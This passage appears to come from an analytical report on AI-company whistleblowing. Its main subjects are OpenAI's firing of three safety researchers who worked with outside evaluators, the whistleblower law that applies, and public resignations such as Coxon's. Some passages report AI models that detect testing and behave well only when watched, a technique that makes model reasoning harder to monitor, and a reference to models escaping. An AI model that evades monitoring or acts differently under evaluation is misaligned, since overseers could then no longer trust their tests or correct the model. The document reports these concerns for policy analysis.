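The three also responded to rumours. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source and point out that the article undermined their own efforts to get AI companies to limit such techniques. That is a reasonable argument about motive, but it can't prove who leaked the information. They had also heard that colleagues suspected them of sharing a memo meant for the board, but OpenAI had never put that accusation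 to them.

A more specific account of OpenAI's suspicions emerged later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically.

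Greenblatt was also one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach, so Korbak had a good reason to be in touch with him. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to OpenAI's directors as a disappearing email, and people who worry about security often use the setting for everything. But a company can fairly complain if staff discuss a sensitive investigation in messages that nobody can check afterwards.

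### What is still unknown

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three over the handling of information, and that working with METR was part of Korbak's job. They disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI refers to "clear policies" and "established" procedures. Korbak and colleagues reply that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". A copy of the relevant policy, with its date, would do much to settle this.

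The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They presumably mean that they never did so without permission, since METR had to see internal transcripts to investigate. The public doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks they shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could be useful to an attacker. The public also doesn't know whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs. METR declined to comment to NPR.

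OpenAI may have good reasons for not telling the public more, since describing leaked information can spread it further and employers usually avoid discussing former staff. But neither reason would stop it from giving the researchers a written explanation in private. If Korbak's account is accurate, the lack of an explanation is the weakest part of OpenAI's conduct, because he can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is.

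### The response since October

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI replied in a memo to staff that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI does not appear to have published any rules for staff who work with evaluators.

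On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but as members of the minority party they could not force him to answer.

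None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI or filed a public complaint. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the week of the firings, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry at about the same time. Both concern the safety and security of AI, not the dismissals.

### Is an evaluator a protected channel?

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who has argued elsewhere for stronger whistleblower laws. Bullock had no firm opinion about the firings, because he didn't know what the employees had shared. But he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations.

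Bullock appears to be right. SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect only reports to certain public bodies and certain people inside the company. METR and Redwood are private organisations, and their staff do not work for OpenAI.

The proposed federal bill comes closest to protecting Korbak. It would protect employees who report a problem inside the company to anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate it. Korbak could argue that OpenAI gave METR this authority when it invited METR into its offices. OpenAI would reply that the investigators were unpaid outsiders with no power to correct anything. OpenAI would probably win, and the bill is not law.

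The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation either, even if they are helping with a government investigation. A company could therefore fire an employee who spoke to an evaluator and end the evaluator's access.

Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures. If it covered any group that called itself a safety organisation, an employee could give a company's secrets to people with no security and no duty of confidentiality. But a narrower rule could protect staff only when they talk to an evaluator their employer has engaged, and only about the subject of that work. The company would have chosen the evaluator and could require it to keep secrets. Some companies might respond by engaging fewer evaluators or narrowing the scope of their work. Lawmakers could make that harder by tying the protection to the state-recognised auditors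 in California's new system.

Korbak may have done nothing wrong by talking to METR. If OpenAI had authorised what he said, he was following instructions. But his dismissal could be legal even if it was unfair.

### Arguing inside the company for safety commitments

Balesni was trying to arrange an agreement between AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the joint letter, he discussed it with board members and senior executives, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. Managers are a protected channel for disclosures, and board members may be too, but it is harder to say whether what he told them counts as a disclosure.

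Section 1102.5 usually doesn't protect an employee for recommending a policy. An employee who says, "We should promise not to build models whose reasoning we can't read," is giving advice, which reveals no violation of law. But if the employee says, "We published a promise to monitor this model's reasoning, and we aren't doing it," and reasonably believes this, the statement is a report that a large frontier developer is breaking SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects it.

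A covered employee could also report that a model with unreadable reasoning poses a catastrophic danger, but a general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor would be too vague to meet SB 53's threshold. All three researchers were probably covered employees, given their jobs.

The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023) that section 1102.5 can protect a report even if the person who receives it already knows about the violation. An employee could therefore still be protected for reporting a problem that OpenAI's leaders already knew about. This helps safety staff, who often raise problems their managers have heard about before.

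The House Democrats described a warning that may be a better example of a protected disclosure. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Whether the law protected this warning depends on what OpenAI had promised publicly and how serious a danger the employees described. If any of the three gave a warning like this, their case would be much stronger than one based on conversations with METR.

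### What each side would have to prove

If Korbak sued OpenAI in California under these laws, he would first have to identify a protected report, such as a message telling his manager that the company was breaking its safety framework. His conversations with METR would not count. Without a protected report, his claim would fail regardless of how OpenAI had treated him.

He would then have to show that the report contributed to his dismissal. California's SB 497 would help him, because its 90-day presumption of retaliation would cover any report under section 1102.5 made since 3 July. The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's whole investigation of it fall within that period.

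If Korbak got that far, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. It would want to produce the policy and proof that he knew about it and broke it. It would also help to show that OpenAI had fired other employees who committed similar violations but had never raised a safety concern. If it had only warned those people, a court might suspect that the policy was an excuse.

OpenAI may be able to show that the Signal messages disappeared but not what they contained, which makes it harder to prove a leak. Korbak couldn't use them to show that he was careful, either. But if a written rule required staff to keep records of their contact with investigators, OpenAI might not need to know the messages' contents.

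Wang's lawyers would probably stress that the explanations for her firing seem to have changed. She says OpenAI told her it fired her over an executive's email, while later reports concern Signal. Courts often treat shifting reasons as a sign that the first one was false. OpenAI could answer that it had already told Fortune and NPR about several violations. Both reasons could be true, and a court would want to know which one OpenAI had written down before it decided to fire her.

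### Two earlier dismissals

In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. Outsiders could see this alliance as another possible motive for the firing, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted on it.

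Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and he sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. He said the company gave him a formal warning for this. The alleged leak was a document about safety and security planning that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He said he had checked it for sensitive information and that sharing documents this way was normal at OpenAI. He also said the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again.

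OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure, and disputed his description of its security. Both accounts could be partly true. He admitted sharing the document, which gave OpenAI a reason it could cite. If the memo also influenced the decision, it might count as a contributing factor under California's test. But the memo was about poor security, which breaks no law by itself, so section 1102.5 might not have protected it. The proposed federal bill would give an employee in his position a better claim, because it covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI.

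The second case was that of Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led OpenAI's product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired her in early January. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, and doubted that the company could keep such material away from teenagers. OpenAI told her it was firing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

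Outsiders can't tell who is right about this either, because the evidence is in personnel files and private messages. OpenAI may have dismissed her for mistreating a colleague, or it may have used the colleague's complaint, even a valid one, as an excuse to remove a critic. The relevant evidence would include when the colleague complained, who decided to investigate, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against people who supported the product. Even if her opposition to the product caused the dismissal, she might have no whistleblower claim unless she had warned that the plan would break a law.

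Several disputed dismissals make retaliation somewhat more plausible, particularly because two of them involve safety researchers accused of sharing too much with outsiders, but they don't necessarily show a pattern of retaliation. Safety staff talk to outside experts more than most of their colleagues do, so they have more opportunities to break confidentiality rules. They are also more likely to have raised a concern before being fired, whatever the reason for the firing.

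### Why OpenAI has to control information

OpenAI has serious reasons to worry about insiders. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. A description of the company's internal network could help an attacker reach a model's weights, and the summer's incidents had already exposed weaknesses in that network.

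Good intentions don't remove these risks. Balesni says he took out sensitive details before sharing material, and he may have judged correctly which details were sensitive. But somebody who works on alignment may not realise that an ordinary diagram would be useful to an attacker, and a company with thousands of employees can't let each of them decide what is safe to share. An honest outside researcher may also have a badly protected phone.

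But strict control also has drawbacks. Checks on personal phones could frighten an employee who has used theirs to contact the Attorney General, even though SB 53 protects such contact. Staff who are unsure of the rules will probably say as little as possible to evaluators, who may then reach the wrong conclusions.

### Rules for talking to evaluators

Better rules could protect secrets without making evaluators depend on whatever a company chooses to show them. Companies could adopt these without waiting for a new law:

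- **Sort the information in advance.** Named staff could freely discuss test results, transcripts and the history of an incident. They would need a second person's approval to share model designs, passwords or details of the network, and evaluators would see these only on the company's own computers.
- **Keep a record that managers can't read at will.** Staff and evaluators would use an approved messaging system that stores every message. Opening the record would require permission from a board committee or an outside lawyer. It could then prove a leak or clear someone of one.
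- **Allow private interviews.** An evaluator could speak to any relevant employee without a manager present, and the employee could mention problems outside the evaluator's agreed scope.
- **Answer quickly.** Someone with authority would decide on a request to share information within two working days, or within hours during an incident. Refusals would go to the evaluator as well as the employee.
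- **Review dismissals.** Before firing anyone over contact with an evaluator, the company would give written reasons and let somebody outside the management chain examine the evidence. An honest mistake would normally lead to a warning, and a deliberate leak to dismissal.

The private interviews would have been especially useful in August. Despite the narrow scope of the Hugging Face investigation, an employee could have told the investigators, without revealing any technical secrets, that the decision to continue testing on 27 June deserved attention.

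A formal system would be slower than a chat on Signal. Korbak and colleagues want "high-bandwidth" contact with outside experts, and a researcher with a half-formed worry may not bother to use a channel that records everything. Informal conversations about published work should therefore be exempt from the system's rules. Someone who completely distrusts the company will not use its messaging system and should go to a lawyer or the Attorney General.

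Companies could also let their evaluators receive whistleblowing reports. The EU's Whistleblower Directive allows an outside body to run a company's internal reporting channel. OpenAI could appoint an evaluator to do this in California and promise in employment contracts not to punish anyone for using the channel. An employee could sue for breach of contract if OpenAI broke that promise, even though SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report.

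## Public resignations and protest from inside

Some AI staff take their concerns to the public instead of a reporting channel, usually as they leave. The best-known example is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent about three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His first post had 169 million views within five days (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Leike's posts about leaving OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million.

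### What Coxon said and what he left out

Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build superintelligence that can improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed no competitor would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build superintelligence first. He suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

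His posts contained opinions, predictions of harm and at least one disclosure, meaning a fact outsiders could not otherwise have learned. "Neither company is acting responsibly" is an opinion, which readers can judge by what the companies have done. The clearest disclosure was his claim, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

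Coxon did not publish an internal document or test result, reveal a hidden incident, or name any of the executives. In an interview the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners in its oversight. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he called AI safe for people to use today.

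He also told Axios that models often detect when someone is testing them. This matters for safety, but AI companies had already described it in their own reports. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman pointed out in *'Gambling with our lives'* that his wider concerns were not new either, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over similar ones.

Coxon knew more about pretraining than about Anthropic. He told Axios he had worked there for four months, but paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it little more than two. He had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate, however. He left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he could not profit from making the company's technology sound more powerful. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as publicly.

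### How colleagues and the company answered

Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. According to paddo, Marks and a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

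Hubinger's 10% attracted the most attention, but it is a personal estimate and was not unusual. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more informative, because he is among the people responsible for making it. Marks's remark also supports Coxon's claim about private fear, although neither of them supplied evidence that an executive had misled anyone.

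Anthropic first responded by telling CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, paddo reports. OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to slow down, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Coxon was more generous, calling the essay "a substantial step" in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). Paddo's judgement looks too harsh now that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by about six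 weeks, though that is still far from a ban.

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. That is fair when it comes to the general public, but Coxon did ask other researchers to stop telling themselves that the technology would arrive whatever they did.

### Other resignations in 2026

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both companies had publicly resigned within about a week of each other in February. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, left on 9 February and posted the letter he had sent to colleagues. According to *'World in peril'* (2026), he warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as AI, and referred to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford. Many commentators guessed that Anthropic had compromised on safety, but Sharma did not identify a particular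 compromise. A letter this general gives the company no specific claim to correct or deny.

The same week, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about the company's decision to test advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and Hitzig feared that advertising based on this information could manipulate them. OpenAI had already made the tests public, so readers could judge her argument without confidential information.

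David Robinson's departure from OpenAI, which became public in early October, deserves more weight than most. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company's culture was broken and that it rushed from one launch to the next without taking enough care. He wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants.

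Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's main argument about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its guardrails. Robinson wrote that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach, which was already widely known. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

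His argument is stronger than a general accusation of carelessness because it would apply even if everyone at OpenAI were careful. A defender could answer that engineers in every industry learn from failures, and that nobody can predict all of a new model's faults by studying it in advance. That is a good defence of releasing a chatbot gradually, but a much weaker one for a system whose first failure could do irreversible damage.

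Robinson left at about the same time as OpenAI fired three safety researchers, but Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch did not report any connection.

### A petition and anonymous accounts

Staff can also protest without leaving. Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. The letter appears to be the "pacing the frontier" petition that Curi says more than 1,000 employees backed. If so, Amodei took the title of his September essay from the petition's phrase.

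An employee who signs a petition gives up much less than one who resigns, and a company would find it hard to punish hundreds of valuable employees at once. Unlike one person's post, a petition can also show that a concern is common. But readers learn little about what the signatories know, because people who have watched a model escape sign the same statement as people who have only read about it.

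Others speak to journalists anonymously. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises a 24 November Axios report based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources described a split between ordinary researchers and executives over how fast to develop AI and whether people can keep control of it. Some experts were confident that people can keep control, while others wanted to pause the training of new models now. The main worries were unreleased models, which are usually more capable than the public ones, and models that behave well only when they notice they are being tested.

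The report draws on more than 20 interviews and seems to be good evidence that the disagreement is real, but it is poor evidence of how many people are on each side. Unhappy staff have more reason to talk to a reporter, and someone "familiar with" a discussion may not have been in the room. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam had publicly raised one of the concerns in September, when he said that models increasingly recognise when someone is watching them.

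| Statement | Kind | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company is acting responsibly (Coxon) | Opinion | They can compare it with the companies' known conduct |
| The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10% (Hubinger) | Opinion | No |
| Companies that race will cut corners (Coxon) | Warning | Not yet, without another insider |
| Trial and error guarantees growing failures (Robinson) | Warning | Partly, against published incidents |
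| Executives are more afraid than they sound (Coxon) | Disclosure | Partly, because colleagues supported it |
| Staff and executives are split over the pace of development (anonymous sources) | Disclosure | Only if more people speak by name |

None of these statements identifies a document that a regulator could request or a decision it could investigate. The two disclosures concern what people inside the companies think, which is useful to voters and lawmakers but would rarely prove that a company had broken a rule. For the same reason, most of the statements probably did not expose the people who made them to trade secret claims.

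### Was Coxon right to speak?

The philosopher Richard De George worked out the standard account of when whistleblowing is justified, partly by considering the Ford engineers who knew that the Pinto car's fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. In *Business Ethics* he starts from the idea that employees owe their employer some loyalty, so going public needs a justification. Employees may do so if they meet three conditions:

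1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. They have reported the danger to their immediate superior and explained their moral concern.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, they have tried the other routes inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

They have a duty to go public only if they meet two more:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
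5. They have good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to themselves.

Coxon's case fits the first condition only loosely, because De George meant a product that will hurt people, and Coxon feared what later models might do. Still, if the chance that AI will kill everyone is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate, it would be odd to dismiss the harm as not serious enough because it is uncertain.

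Coxon does not appear to have said publicly whether he first took his concerns to managers or the board, so outsiders cannot tell whether he met the second and third conditions. Raising them internally may not have made much difference, because Anthropic's chief executive already accepted most of what Coxon believed. They disagreed about whether to keep building, which a compliance officer could not have settled.

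He did not meet the fourth condition, because he offered no documents, and he probably failed the fifth, since he told ABC that he had not been hoping for any big response. Under De George's conditions, then, he had no duty to speak, and whether he was permitted to speak depends on what he had done inside the company. Making permission depend on that seems too strict for someone who expressed an opinion and revealed no secrets. The conditions make most sense when a whistleblower is about to expose confidential information or accuse a company of specific misconduct.

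Michael Davis objected to this account in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He argued that if the purpose of whistleblowing is to prevent harm, many famous whistleblowers failed. One of his examples is Roger Boisjoly, a booster engineer who had opposed the Challenger launch. Boisjoly testified to the presidential commission after the astronauts had died.

Davis thinks whistleblowers are mainly trying to stop being complicit in a wrong. He argues that a person has a duty to reveal what they learned through voluntary work for a legitimate organisation if they believe the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The person does not have to expect success or show that anyone will be hurt.

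Davis's account fits Coxon much better. Some critics thought his work on pretraining rather than safety counted against him. For Davis it would count in his favor, because pretraining is how companies make models more capable, and Coxon was helping to build the thing he feared. Resigning ended his contribution, but both companies still benefited from the work he had already done. By speaking out, he could at least stop supporting that work through his silence.

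It is unclear whether Anthropic was doing wrong. Coxon had not seen it compromise safety, so any wrongdoing would have to consist of taking part in the race at all. Hubinger shares his fear of extinction but stays, presumably because he thinks the world is safer with a cautious company at the front. Under Davis's theory, neither of them has a duty to blow the whistle if Hubinger is right, but if Coxon is right, everyone at Anthropic who agrees with him may have one. The theory helps explain their disagreement but cannot be used to decide who is right, because that depends on whether a cautious competitor makes the race safer.

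Coxon was probably entitled to speak, because he kept the company's secrets and told the truth as he saw it. It is harder to argue that he had a duty to speak. A tester who has proof that a company hid a dangerous result would have a much stronger duty under either theory.

### What protest has changed

The clearest effects are on politics. Brockman's $25 million donation was cancelled, and OpenAI supported the Illinois and California bills after a period of resisting regulation.

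Staff take some of the credit for the bills, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that while the company valued internal debate, its positions ultimately depend on how quickly its technology is advancing. Curi's other sources say that executives have also adapted to a political backlash and greater scrutiny of safety incidents, and now try to shape rules they expect to come anyway. These explanations could all be true. The donation is better evidence of staff influence than the bills are, because it was a specific decision about a group that researchers had openly criticised.

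Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with the government earlier in the year.

It is much harder to credit Coxon with a change of policy. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's posts, but it also followed the Hugging Face breach and the July letter. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but paddo says Sanders was already drafting it. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "hoax". The posts made the subject harder to avoid and may have made it easier for people like Hubinger to speak, but view counts cannot measure either effect.

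### Why some staff have power and others don't

A few researchers can influence a company because it would struggle to replace them. Curi reports that competition for them has pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to post their opinions on X. When one of them leaves, the company loses knowledge that nobody has written down, and colleagues may follow. California generally does not enforce noncompete agreements, so a rival may have that knowledge within weeks. These risks give executives a reason to listen before anyone threatens to resign.

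A contracted tester has almost none of this power. The company can let the contract expire without giving a reason and have another tester take over the next week. The tester may never meet an executive, and a public complaint from an unknown contractor is unlikely to reach 169 million people. But the tester may have seen a more alarming result than any famous researcher has.

Junior employees are somewhere in between. They have fewer outside offers and less money saved, and some need their employer to sponsor a visa. New employees may also have equity that is about to vest. According to Coxon, equity at Anthropic takes six months to vest, and he left two months before his would have. His OpenAI equity, which a first-time employee would not have had, may have made leaving early easier to afford.

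Bargaining power therefore depends on what someone is worth to the company, and little on how much they know about a danger. Even well-known staff can misjudge how much they have. Curi describes OpenAI's October firings as a signal that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. Safety researchers may be more exposed than the people who make models more capable, because losing the latter hurts a company sooner. Legal protection matters most to employees who cannot protect themselves by threatening to leave.

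### Objections to protest from inside

Some officials resent the influence of these unelected researchers. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that they had "neutered" OpenAI, which no longer led on policy. Policymakers also complained that AI companies switch between opposing and supporting the same proposal. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner.

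The objection has some force. A small group of highly paid people could use the same leverage to block a sensible rule or a legitimate government contract, and they own shares in the companies whose policies they are trying to change. But if they kept quiet, the decisions would go back to executives, who are also unelected and own more shares. Researchers who argue in public at least give other people the chance to answer them, which makes their influence easier to defend than private hints that they might leave.

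Another complaint is that people who protest choose what to reveal. Coxon could describe frightened executives without quoting them in context, and Anthropic could not easily reply without publishing private conversations. Anonymous sources are even harder to answer. Coxon's critics also found that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy had shared the post within 15 minutes. This suggests some planning, which is slightly at odds with his remark that he was not hoping for a big response. But people who want to be heard often brief a journalist first, and paddo rightly points out that the planning does not affect what Coxon's colleagues confirmed. An independent review of the evidence is the best protection against selective claims, but public protest seldom provides one.

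The most serious objection is that resignations remove the people a company most needs. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that those who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, although they would have complained most effectively if they had stayed. Robinson knew how OpenAI had justified 12 launches. His successor will probably know less about what OpenAI promised last time, and may be slower to notice a broken promise.

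Staying also has drawbacks, because an employee may lend their reputation to decisions they oppose or keep postponing an objection until it is too late. Coxon was not doing safety work at Anthropic, so his departure did little to weaken it.

Anthropic's history shows how hard it is to judge these departures in advance. Its seven founders left OpenAI partly because they thought its leaders were putting commercial growth ahead of safety. They created a company whose alignment lead can discuss human extinction in public without losing his job. They also deprived OpenAI of experienced safety researchers and became its strongest competitor in the race that Coxon resigned to protest.
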